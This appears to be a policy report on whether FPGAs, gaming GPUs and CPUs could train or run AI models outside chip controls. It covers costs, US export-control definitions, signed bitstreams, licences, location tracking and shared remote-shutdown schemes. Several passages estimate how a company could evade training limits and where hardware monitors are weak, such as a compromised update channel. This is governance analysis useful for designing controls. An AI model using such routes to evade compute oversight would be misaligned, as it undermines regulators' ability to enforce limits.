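Engineers have run language models on FPGAs many times. Yang and colleagues added support for the MXFP4 number format to their U55C board by loading a new bitstream. The board then generated text 1.54 times as fast on average with MXFP4 weights as with 16-bit weights, and up to 1.87 times as fast.

An owner can rearrange an FPGA's resources but not add to them, and wiring can run out before logic does. In the same work, the new design used 64% more DSP slices than one for 16-bit numbers alone. When the engineers kept the original vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication, their software could not route all the wires. They halved the unit's width, and it became a bottleneck for the largest model. The design by He and colleagues used at most half of each type of resource on the V80, yet it occupied 80% of the logic clusters.

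Training results are much more modest. In *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) presented what they call the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. Their largest model had about 23 million weights, which took up 93.5 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. It learned to classify questions about air travel rather than to write text.

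To keep everything in the chip's own memory, Tian and colleagues replaced each large weight matrix with a chain of small factors. A 768 by 768 matrix, for example, holds 589,824 numbers. If each side is split into 12 × 8 × 8, and neighbouring factors share an index with 12 values, the six factors together hold

12 × 12 + 4 × (12 × 8 × 12) + 12 × 12 = 4,896 numbers,

or 120 times fewer. Training adjusts the factors directly and never builds the full matrix. The FPGA used up to four times less energy than an RTX 3090 gaming GPU running the same compressed training. That comparison favours the FPGA, because the method consists of many tiny operations in sequence, which leave most of a GPU idle.

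The more recent *NeuronFabric* (2026) describes a language model with 334,000 weights that learned to imitate Shakespeare. It was trained in an ordinary computer program written as a blueprint for a chip, and the next step is to run the same training on an FPGA. A model with 70 billion weights is about 3,000 times larger than the largest one Tian and colleagues trained, so any estimate for frontier training on FPGAs has to come from specifications.

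### What a frontier training run would cost

A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (7.78 million seconds) needs a sustained 1.29 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s provides 396 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs about 3,250 H100s. If an FPGA sustained 10 trillion FLOP/s, the same run would need about 129,000 FPGAs.

That assumption is too generous for current chips. AMD's *Versal HBM Series Product Brief* lists a peak of up to 17.5 trillion FLOP/s for the series that includes the V80. The V80's 10,848 DSP blocks, each doing two FLOP per clock tick, would have to run at about 800 megahertz to reach that peak. The design by He and colleagues reached 250 megahertz, and they put the card's peak at that speed at 5.3 trillion FLOP/s. This peak is the same for 16-bit and 32-bit numbers because the DSP blocks have no circuits for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.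 At 40% of peak, a V80 would sustain between 2.1 and 7 trillion FLOP/s.

AMD lists the V80 at $9,495, with a maximum power of 190 watts. The table uses assumed values of $30,000 and 700 watts for an H100, and excludes servers, networks and cooling.

| | H100 | V80 at AMD's peak speed | V80 at 250 megahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Chips or cards needed | 3,250 | 184,000 | 607,000 |
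| Purchase price | $98 million | $1.7 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Maximum power | 2.3 megawatts | 35 megawatts | 115 megawatts |
| Electricity for 90 days at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.5 million | $7.5 million | $25 million |

The FPGAs would cost 18 to 59 times as much as the H100s. They would also use at least 15 times as much power, although FPGAs often use less energy than GPUs when generating answers for a single user.

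Memory and links are not the main obstacle. The V80 has 32 gigabytes of memory that it can access at 820 gigabytes per second, and its network ports can send 100 gigabytes per second. Per unit of peak arithmetic speed, it has about 14 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 13 times the link bandwidth. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.12 terabytes of memory, which 35 V80s or 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each would provide.

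The number of cards is the bigger problem. AMD's *Alveo V80 Product Brief* describes connecting "hundreds of accelerators over Ethernet", and this run would need hundreds of thousands. If each card failed once every ten years on average, a cluster of 184,000 would have about 50 failures a day, compared with fewer than one among the H100s. Someone would also have to design circuits for the backward pass and the weight updates.

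Lower precision would help if models could be trained that way. AMD lists a peak of 75 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for the V80's series. At 40% of that peak, 43,000 cards costing about $410 million would be enough. But the developer would have to train a frontier model mostly in 8-bit integers, which cover a much narrower range of values than floating-point numbers.

Smaller training runs cost proportionally less. The draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP. Reaching that in 90 days would take 184 to 607 V80 cards, costing $1.7 million to $5.8 million. A start-up or a university could afford this, so FPGAs are a realistic way to evade a limit this low. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the agreement would ban training, would need at least 18,400 cards and $174 million, which makes FPGAs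 a poor way to evade a limit on frontier training.

### What inference would cost

A single board can run a small model. On Yang and colleagues' U55C, Llama 3.1 8B generated 36.8 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* lists the board at $4,747. Over four years of continuous use, it would produce about 4.6 billion tokens, at a cost of $1.02 for hardware and 5 cents for electricity per million tokens.

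An H100 can serve 64 users at once by fetching the model's weights, at two bytes each, in 4.8 milliseconds and using them to write one token for each user. That allows at most 13,300 tokens per second, and somewhat fewer because the chip must also read each user's context. Matching this rate would take about 360 U55C boards, each serving one user, costing $1.7 million and drawing 24 kilowatts in total.

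An FPGA design that served several users at once would narrow the gap, but only until arithmetic became the bottleneck. By the formula for arithmetic intensity in the previous section, a V80 would reach that point at between 6 and 22 users, depending on its clock speed, and an H100 at about 345.

Larger open-weight models need more boards. Yang and colleagues note that most of the 2.8 trillion weights in Kimi K3, an open-weight model, were released in MXFP4. At 4.25 bits per weight, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. It would fill 47 V80s, which have a list price of $446,000 in total. No published design runs Kimi K3 on FPGAs, and splitting it across that many boards would take considerable engineering, but a medium-sized company could afford the hardware.

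A single V80 card can also fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens of text takes at most about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. At 2.1 trillion FLOP/s, the V80 would need less than three days, compared with 20 minutes on an H100. The card has enough memory if the developer trains only a small adapter. A rule meant to stop people from changing how existing models behave would therefore have to cover individual FPGA cards, whereas a rule about frontier training could focus on very large orders.

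### Supply in the United States and China

The Atlantic Council estimates the world FPGA market at about $10 billion a year, or 1.4% of all semiconductor sales (the think tank's figure of 0.02% appears to be an error). Buying V80s for one frontier run would cost the equivalent of 17% to 58% of annual FPGA sales. The real strain on supply would be greater, because most FPGAs sold are smaller chips made with older processes.

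Sourceability's *AI chip demand is contributing to ongoing FPGA shortage* (2026) reports FPGA delivery times of 52 weeks or more and attributes them to demand from data centres. Sourceability sells electronic components and may benefit when buyers fear shortages. AMD's page for the V80 lists a delivery time of 10 weeks, but that is unlikely to apply to an order for 184,000 cards. A buyer on that scale would have to approach AMD directly, long before training could begin.

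American companies lead in FPGA design and in the software that produces bitstreams, while factories in the United States and allied places such as Taiwan make most of the chips. Lee, Kidd and Schneier's main concern in *Reprogramming the future* (2025) is that this may change. China's national chip fund has announced three rounds of investment since 2014, worth an estimated $21 billion, $28.9 billion and $47.5 billion. The money covers the whole chip industry, but some of it has gone to FPGA companies. Lee and colleagues expect new Chinese capacity within one to three years of their June 2025 brief, and think it could undercut American suppliers.

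Chinese companies still concentrate on low- and mid-range FPGAs. The largest, Anlogic, sells mainly to industrial and car companies, and three American firms outsell it even in China. A developer using such chips would fare worse than in the calculation above, because smaller FPGAs have fewer DSP blocks and usually no high-bandwidth memory. The chips matter more for the long-term reach of a rule, because the United States could require AMD to add a licence check to its FPGAs but has no such power over Anlogic. In 2017 the United States blocked a Chinese purchase of Lattice, an American FPGA company, on national security grounds.

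### Signed bitstreams

FPGAs already have some of the mechanisms needed to control what an owner loads. AMD's *Versal Premium Series Gen 2 Product Brief* describes a management controller, separate from the programmable logic, that handles start-up, configuration and security. On a chip that requires signatures, the controller checks the bitstream's signature before loading it, much as secure boot checks firmware. If the developer has also encrypted the bitstream, the controller decrypts it with a key stored in the chip.

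Encryption stops rivals from copying the design, and the signature stops outsiders from replacing it. In ordinary use, both protect the company that builds a product around the FPGA, and that company holds the keys. Under a workload limit, however, the company itself may try to load a forbidden design, so the manufacturer or a regulator would have to hold the signing key and approve every bitstream.

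This would be a heavy burden for engineers. A team that compiles a new version twice each working day would need about 500 approvals a year. The regulator could exempt small FPGAs, or let developers use unsigned bitstreams on a limited number of boards.

An FPGA's workload can also change after its bitstream is approved. If the approved circuit contains a processor or a programmable matrix unit, the chip's owner can run new software on it without loading a new bitstream. Many FPGAs can also replace part of their logic while the rest keeps running, so the controller has to check these later changes as well as the first load. Researchers have broken the bitstream protection of several commercial FPGA families, and a hardware flaw can be impossible to repair on chips already sold.

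### Screening by cloud companies

Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs have more control than a manufacturer, since they keep the boards. Amazon, for example, checks the designs customers upload and turns them into the final bitstreams itself. Such checks are mainly meant to catch circuits that could damage a board, interfere with Amazon's own logic or spy on other customers.

A cloud company could add a search for AI designs, but it would have trouble telling them apart from other designs. Large arrays of multipliers feeding adders also appear in radar, video and wireless equipment. The compiled design might not keep the names engineers gave its parts, and a customer could have good reasons to keep the original code secret. If the design includes a processor, the company would also have to predict what future software will do on it, which Rice's theorem rules out in general.

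The customer's identity and the number of boards are better evidence than the circuit itself. A cloud company would notice a request for 10,000 FPGAs even if it couldn't interpret the circuit, but it would not notice a customer fine-tuning a small model on one board. It also can't see FPGAs that customers buy and install themselves.

### Caps on arithmetic and memory

A manufacturer could instead limit the fixed resources on each chip. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) lists 90 to 1,312 DSP blocks for the first AI Edge series, 2,256 to 3,976 for the RF series (for radio equipment), and 7,392 to 10,848 for the series that includes the V80. If AMD sold no FPGA with more than 2,000 blocks, a frontier run at AMD's peak speed would need about a million cards instead of 184,000. But the cap would also rule out every chip in the RF series.

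The effect on low-precision inference would be smaller than these numbers indicate, because lookup tables can take over some of the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues calculate that tables could replace 2,048 DSP slices in their design, or 22.7% of the U55C's total, by using another 13% of the board's tables. To also block this method and the stored results that He and colleagues use, a cap would have to cover lookup tables and on-chip memory too, which would make the chip less useful for nearly everything.

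Limiting memory bandwidth would hinder inference more. In Yang and colleagues' design, generating one token with Llama 3.1 8B requires 6.73 gigabytes of memory traffic. With a single channel of ordinary DDR4 memory, at 25.6 gigabytes per second, the board could generate at most 3.8 tokens per second instead of 36.8. The owner cannot build high-bandwidth memory out of the chip's reconfigurable logic or add it to a finished chip. However, customers in genomics and finance buy these cards for their fast memory, so a card without it would have little appeal for them. A bandwidth cap would also add little protection against training large models, because training them on FPGAs is already so slow.

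### A licence outside the programmable logic

The management controller could also check an operating licence. The controller is a fixed circuit, so the owner's bitstream cannot remove it. It would block any design from loading without a valid licence, and could slow the chip's clocks or cut its power when the licence's allowance ran out. The check would work the same way whether the design was for radar or for a language model.

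The meter would have to differ from the one on a GPU. The controller cannot easily count FLOP on a chip whose owner designs the arithmetic circuits. Clock cycles are also a weak measure, because an FPGA design can run on a slow clock and do more in each cycle. It is harder to do the same work with less energy, so the regulator could issue licences in kilowatt-hours and add up the totals for each company. A V80 running at 190 watts uses about 132 kilowatt-hours in 29 days.

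Such a licence would be unacceptable for many FPGAs. The Atlantic Council lists them among the parts of Javelin missiles, F-35 fighter jets, Volvo cars and 5G networks. No army would buy a missile that stopped working unless a regulator renewed its licence, and a car maker is unlikely to accept the same condition for its driver assistance. A rule would probably have to require licences only for large data-centre cards.

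### Reconfigurable checks

Reconfigurability can also help the regulator. A guarantee processor that monitors accelerators has to keep up with new number formats, new training methods and new ways of disguising workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, did much better once it was trained on examples of the disguise in use. If the monitoring logic is in an FPGA, the regulator can distribute an improved version within days, whereas updating a fixed circuit would require a new chip.

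An FPGA would suit the network interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose. AMD's brief says the V80 has encryption circuits for inspecting network traffic as it passes through, and the card's ports are as fast as a modern network card's. Signed bitstreams also work better for this use than for limiting the owner's designs, because the regulator writes the monitoring circuit and can sign a few versions of its own instead of judging thousands of other people's designs.

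An FPGA could also recover from some failures that would ruin a fixed design, such as the theft of the private key for Petrie's security blocks. On an FPGA, the regulator could replace both the key and the signature method, provided the chip's controller used a separate key that was still secret. This makes the update channel the obvious target, because someone who can load an unauthorised bitstream could replace the monitor with a circuit that approves everything.

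### Gaming GPUs and CPUs as substitutes

An owner who wants to avoid restricted accelerators has easier options than FPGAs. The table repeats the calculation for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, using manufacturers' specifications and assuming every chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's gaming GPU from 2025. The Xeon 6980P is an Intel server CPU with 128 cores, each with a small matrix unit.

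| Chip | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Number needed | Price at launch or list price | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3,250 | $98 million (assumed) | 2.3 megawatts |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 15,300 | $31 million | 8.8 megawatts |
| Xeon 6980P | 262 | 12,300 | $153 million | 6.1 megawatts |
| V80 at AMD's peak speed | 17.5 | 184,000 | $1.7 billion | 35 megawatts |

The gaming GPUs' apparent price advantage over the H100s is misleading, because shops have often charged far more than the launch price of $1,999 and the cards lack the fast links that data-centre GPUs use to work together. A developer would probably sustain less than 40% of peak. Even at 20% of peak and twice the launch price, the cards would cost about $123 million, a fourteenth of what the V80s would. The CPU figure is also optimistic, since software for training on CPUs is less developed. An older server CPU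 with 64 cores and no matrix units peaks at around 10 trillion FLOP/s, in the same range as the FPGA.

An ordinary computer is enough to run a small model. A desktop with two channels of DDR5 memory, which millions of people already own, can read about 90 gigabytes per second. The same 8-billion-weight model requires reading 6.73 gigabytes per token, so the desktop could generate up to 13 tokens per second, about a third of the U55C's speed.

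If a rule on training covered only data-centre accelerators, a company trying to evade it would turn to gaming GPUs before FPGAs, because they are cheaper, widely available and run the same software. Gaming GPUs would also be easier to restrict than FPGAs. NVIDIA signs their firmware and once used it to slow Ethereum mining, so it could add a licence check much as it would to an H100. FPGAs are much less useful for evasion, but they become attractive if a rule covers GPUs and CPUs well, if its threshold is low enough for a few hundred cards to matter, or if the company already owns many FPGAs.

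An FPGA design can also be a first step towards a chip without limits. Tian and colleagues describe their training accelerator as groundwork for a future ASIC, and He and colleagues say engineers could turn their language model accelerator into an ASIC by replacing the FPGA-specific parts. An ASIC would avoid most of an FPGA's penalty in speed and power, but it would need a chip factory willing to make it, and a government can watch a few advanced factories more easily than every laboratory that owns an FPGA.

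## Which chips would a rule have to cover, and who would control them?

A government can learn how many advanced chips exist by monitoring chip factories, but the same factories also make processors for phones, cars and game consoles, so a rule has to define which chips it restricts. The United States has been revising one such definition for its export controls since October 2022.

### Does the US definition include FPGAs?

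US export rules sort goods into numbered categories, and 3A090 covers chips that do fast arithmetic. A note to the category lists the kinds of chip it includes, such as GPUs, TPUs, ASICs and field-programmable logic devices (the legal term for FPGAs and similar chips). A seller therefore cannot avoid the category by arguing that an FPGA is a different kind of product from a GPU.

Whether the category covers a chip depends more on the chip's speed than its name. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the category as two simpler paragraphs. The first covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also reaches a TPP of 5.92 per square millimetre of silicon. The second adds some slower or less dense chips. The category exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their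 makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

| Chip | TPP, from its peak speed | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño, for inference | 53,600 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | Yes |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, for gaming | 6,700 | Yes |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 D, for gaming in China | 4,750 | No |
| Intel Xeon 6980P server CPU | 4,200 | No |
| AMD VC2802, an FPGA with AI engines | 1,700 | No |
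| AMD V80, an FPGA card | 600 | No |

The V80 reaches only an eighth of the main threshold and does not meet the lower ones either, so 3A090 lists FPGAs but does not cover one of the most powerful FPGA cards on sale. The VC2802 is borderline. At its speed, 3A090 would apply only if AMD marketed the chip for data centres and its silicon measured less than about 530 square millimetres.

An older category, 3A001, controls FPGAs for reasons unrelated to AI. It covers those with more than 700 input and output connections, or with serial links that carry at least 500 gigabits per second. The V80's network ports alone carry 800 gigabits per second. An exporter may therefore need a licence for an FPGA because it communicates quickly, even though it computes too slowly to count as an AI chip.

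### Type, performance or use

A definition by chip type is easy to apply at a border, where an inspector can read the label. But it covers a cheap FPGA in a car in the same way as the largest data-centre card, and it needs amending whenever someone invents a new kind of chip.

A rule could apply a performance threshold to any kind of chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the race to build advanced AI, counts a chip as relevant to AI if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,000 in total and at least 4 per square millimetre. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, is just above that threshold. But a performance threshold ignores what the chip can be used for. OpenAI markets Jalapeño for inference, yet it scores more than three times as high as an H100, which can train any kind of model.

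Manufacturers can also design chips to score just below any threshold. NVIDIA built the RTX 5090 D to score 4,750, or 99% of the limit. The chip is dense enough in performance to be covered under the density test, but it falls outside the category because NVIDIA sells it for games. The rule thus relies partly on what the maker says the product is for.

A rule based on use depends on what happens to the chip after the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the US rule that took effect on 19 November, describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that serve companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China and some other countries. The requirement applies if the computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s.

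A data centre just below that limit could still rent out 750 H100s. At the sustained speed assumed in earlier sections, they would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. A customer could also try to split a project among several data centres. Regulators therefore need to know who is behind each account, but not which program the customer runs, because the limit concerns the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power.

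| Rule | What it catches well | What it misses | When someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type | Products with a clear label | New designs, and the difference between fast and slow chips | At the sale or the border |
| By performance | Fast chips of any kind | Many slow chips together, and chips just below the limit | Once, in a laboratory |
| By use | Large services to forbidden customers | Customers who hide behind other companies | For as long as the chip runs |

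The US rules combine all of these. The limit on use applies only to chips that meet the performance test, so it would not cover a data centre full of V80s.

Regulators can also apply controls at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) presumes that a chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process belongs in 3A090 unless a trusted company vouches for it. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion, so it would fail that test even though it can run only one small model. Holland & Knight explain that under the November 2026 rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers headquartered in some countries,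 including Israel, cannot obtain authorised status.

This would make it hard to turn an FPGA design into an unrestricted ASIC, as the previous section described, because the designer would need a factory outside the rule's reach. It would also give the US government a say over chip companies in countries that never agreed to the rule.

### Plan A and the home computer

Export controls mostly don't restrict consumer hardware, but a plan to hold back AI for a decade might have to. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is smarter than humans in every way.

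The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on a draft of the plan, describes its chip controls in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling a chip would need permission. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed.

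These rules cover specialised AI chips. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. He thinks even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. The danger would grow if an economic boom greatly increased production. With twice as many devices of the same kind in use, 2.5–5% would be enough.

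The plan suggests two remedies if output seems to be heading for about twice its current level. One is cap-and-trade, in which the government caps production, issues permits up to the cap and lets manufacturers trade them. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI. If governments did both, the cap would apply only to chips of the old design, and manufacturers could make as many of the new ones as they liked. Without a boom, Alexander expects output to reach the trigger in the mid-2030s.

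He argues that nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence to buy one. Buyers might pay a tax for some years, until manufacturers switched to the new chips. The plan uses a similar measure for computing power in general. In their summary of the scenario, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox say that revenue from compute permits funds a citizens' dividend at a time when only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

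The estimate for phones and ordinary computers is a poor guide to gaming GPUs, which are much closer to AI chips. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It finds that a Chinese stockpile of consumer GPUs would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, although it would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. To stop training at that scale, governments would have to monitor large purchases of gaming GPUs long before total output doubled.

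### What would a chip that cannot train look like?

Alexander gives the purpose of the redesigned chip but no specification, and the purpose is hard to achieve because games and AI use some of the same arithmetic. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of each point by a 4-by-4 matrix. A language model does the same with much larger matrices. Games now also contain AI, such as NVIDIA's DLSS software, which sharpens images and fills in missing ones. DLSS has used a transformer since 2025 and runs it on the card's matrix units.

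Manufacturers could remove the matrix units and give up the features that depend on them. An A100 would keep only a sixteenth of its peak speed, but an RTX 5090 would keep half. The 5090's ordinary circuits do about 105 trillion FLOP/s, and its matrix units do about 210 trillion in the 16-bit format common in training.

The RTX 5090 D comes closest to a real example. NVIDIA lowered its listed AI performance by 29% compared with the RTX 5090 but left the number of general-purpose cores and the amount of memory unchanged, and the card plays games about as well. So a designer can slow AI work without slowing graphics much. But a developer could make up for a 29% cut by buying 1.4 times as many cards.

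Slower links would hinder training across many cards, as they do in a fixed set. But a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would also disrupt some games, because a games console or PC moves several gigabytes of scenery per second from its drive to its graphics memory.

The remaining option is a chip that detects training and stops it, as NVIDIA's cards once did with Ethereum mining. False alarms would then affect students, researchers and people who adapt small models at home. Some owners object to any such control because they do not want a manufacturer or government to decide which programs their computers may run. Others build powerful workstations from old server parts, so a rule written for data centres would affect them too as those parts became cheap.

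Critics also expect manufacturers to design chips just below whatever limit the law sets, as has already happened twice, with the H800 and the RTX 5090 D. They expect such chips to become the cheapest legal way to train AI, and regulators to respond with a lower limit that covers more ordinary products. Regulators could set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a chip just under it would do little harm.

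That margin would shrink over time. The RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has a higher TPP than the A100, the leading data-centre chip of 2020. A fixed limit would eventually cover most gaming computers, whereas a limit that rose with the market would let home computers train models that had once required a data centre. Better training methods would have the same effect without any new chips. If developers learned to train a model with half the computation, half as many phones and computers would be enough.

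### What the law requires so far

No government has adopted anything like the redesigned consumer chip. The US measures closest to becoming law concern where data-centre chips are and who has them.

On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor inventories of them, to stop them from being diverted to countries such as China.

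*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware, physical protection or periodic on-site inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and would have a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. The bill requires some way of verifying a chip's location but does not require the chip itself to report it, which explains why news reports about that version disagreed.

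Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive. A location signal would avoid this problem. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls such signals the toughest option under the act. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Servers in several places can narrow down its location.

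The chip industry's trade group, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment, according to Newsroom America, which takes the account from *MIT Technology Review*.

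NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery. The focus on cloud companies follows allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

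None of this restricts what a registered chip computes.

### Remote shutdown as leverage

If a tracker shows that a chip has moved, the obvious next step for a government would be to switch the chip off. The essay *Keep the Future Human* lists what a "governor" could do with suitable hardware: shut chips down based on their location, decide which chips may connect to one another, and license a set amount of training or inference. Whoever held these powers could use them against a smuggler or against a country in a trade dispute.

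In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and found that a remote lock kept it from working. Few people outside Russia objected, but a government that buys foreign chips for its hospitals, banks or army has to consider that a supplier could disable them remotely too. Requiring a licence to operate a chip creates the same dependence, because the issuer can decline to renew the licence.

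On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Even proposing a control can therefore reduce a manufacturer's sales, and the customers it loses may turn to domestic chips that have no controls.

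Days after the summons, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that rejected kill switches altogether. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the brakes. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells to customers all over the world, but the technical point still stands. Theft of a shutdown key could do more damage than theft of a licence key, because the thief could halt every data centre that depended on the key rather than just unlock chips illegally.

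Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a key that would let officials listen in, and two government agencies each held half of it. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption. The project collapsed within a few years. Splitting the key had not won over foreign customers or civil liberties groups, because the same government held both halves.

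### Sharing the key

Plan A would give two rivals, the United States and China, the power to halt chips at any time. Alexander writes that the chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either country do this, with cruder kill switches until the software is ready. *AI 2040* calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction". Either side could punish cheating, and neither could use the switch for blackmail without inviting the same in return. Other countries would receive a share of the world's computing power for joining, but on this description they would have no power to halt the chips.

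The number of governments that have to agree makes a large difference. Suppose each has a 5% chance per year of ordering an unjustified halt, or of losing its key to someone who does. Suppose also that each has an 80% chance of ordering a halt when a dangerous training run really is under way. If the governments act independently, the chances are:

| Who can halt the chips | Unjustified halt in a year | Halt during a dangerous run |
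|---|---|---|
| One government | 5% | 80% |
| Either of two | 9.8% | 96% |
| Two together | 0.25% | 64% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 94% |

The values are illustrative, but they show why Plan A's arrangement is good at stopping cheats and bad at preventing needless shutdowns. Requiring both governments to agree to a shutdown would reverse this and would also let each protect its own projects. Requiring three of five governments to agree does well on both counts if the five are independent. If three were close allies who always voted together, the other two would have no influence. Approval by several governments would also need new hardware, which Ansari rates as speculative.

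Shared control works only if it covers nearly all the chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspections would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites, and China could be similarly confident about American chips. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s, up to 15,000 could still be outside those sites, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in 19 days.

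Publishing the design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor, would answer part of China's complaint about the H20, because buyers could look for hidden functions. Buyers would still have to confirm that the chips they received matched the published design, which they could do by taking apart a random sample. If 1% of the chips in a delivery had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. This only works if inspectors can see the alteration, which is why a small, slow processor made with an older process would be easier to trust than a complete accelerator.

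### Surveillance and wider use

Alexander argues that critics exaggerate the threat to liberty. He compares the proposed rules with those for Xanax and Adderall, whose factories and pharmacies also must register and accept inspections. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from around the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. That estimate is a compromise between his own guess (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and an AI model's. He also points out that hardly anyone protested when the US government began requiring identity checks on chip buyers' own customers in January 2026.

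Inspections of factories and data centres would not affect most people directly, but consumer chips that block AI training would put the control inside a device that people own. Such a system could still do harm even though governments and companies already watch people in other ways.

Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it. Recent history partly supports the fear that controls expand. The US rules first covered the speed of chips and their links, then memory, shipments and remote customers. Fleet Intelligence was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, but a year later the company required some customers to use it. The US has also loosened its rules at times, as with the H200.

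Lawmakers could reduce the risk by specifying what a mechanism may do. A tracker that reports only a chip's identity and approximate location reveals little about its owner's work, and if its code is public, outsiders can check that it has no command for switching the chip off. A manufacturer could still add that command later in a signed firmware update, so the law would have to cover updates too.

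A rule could also limit only data-centre chips. This would exempt gamers and carmakers, and leave few enough owners for inspectors to visit. Gaming GPUs would then be the cheapest substitute, but the rule could address that by counting the total performance of the chips in one building, whatever they are called. If the threshold were 12 million TPP, which the United States now uses for remote access, the rule would apply to buildings with at least about 1,800 RTX 5090s or 20,000 V80s, far more than any household has.
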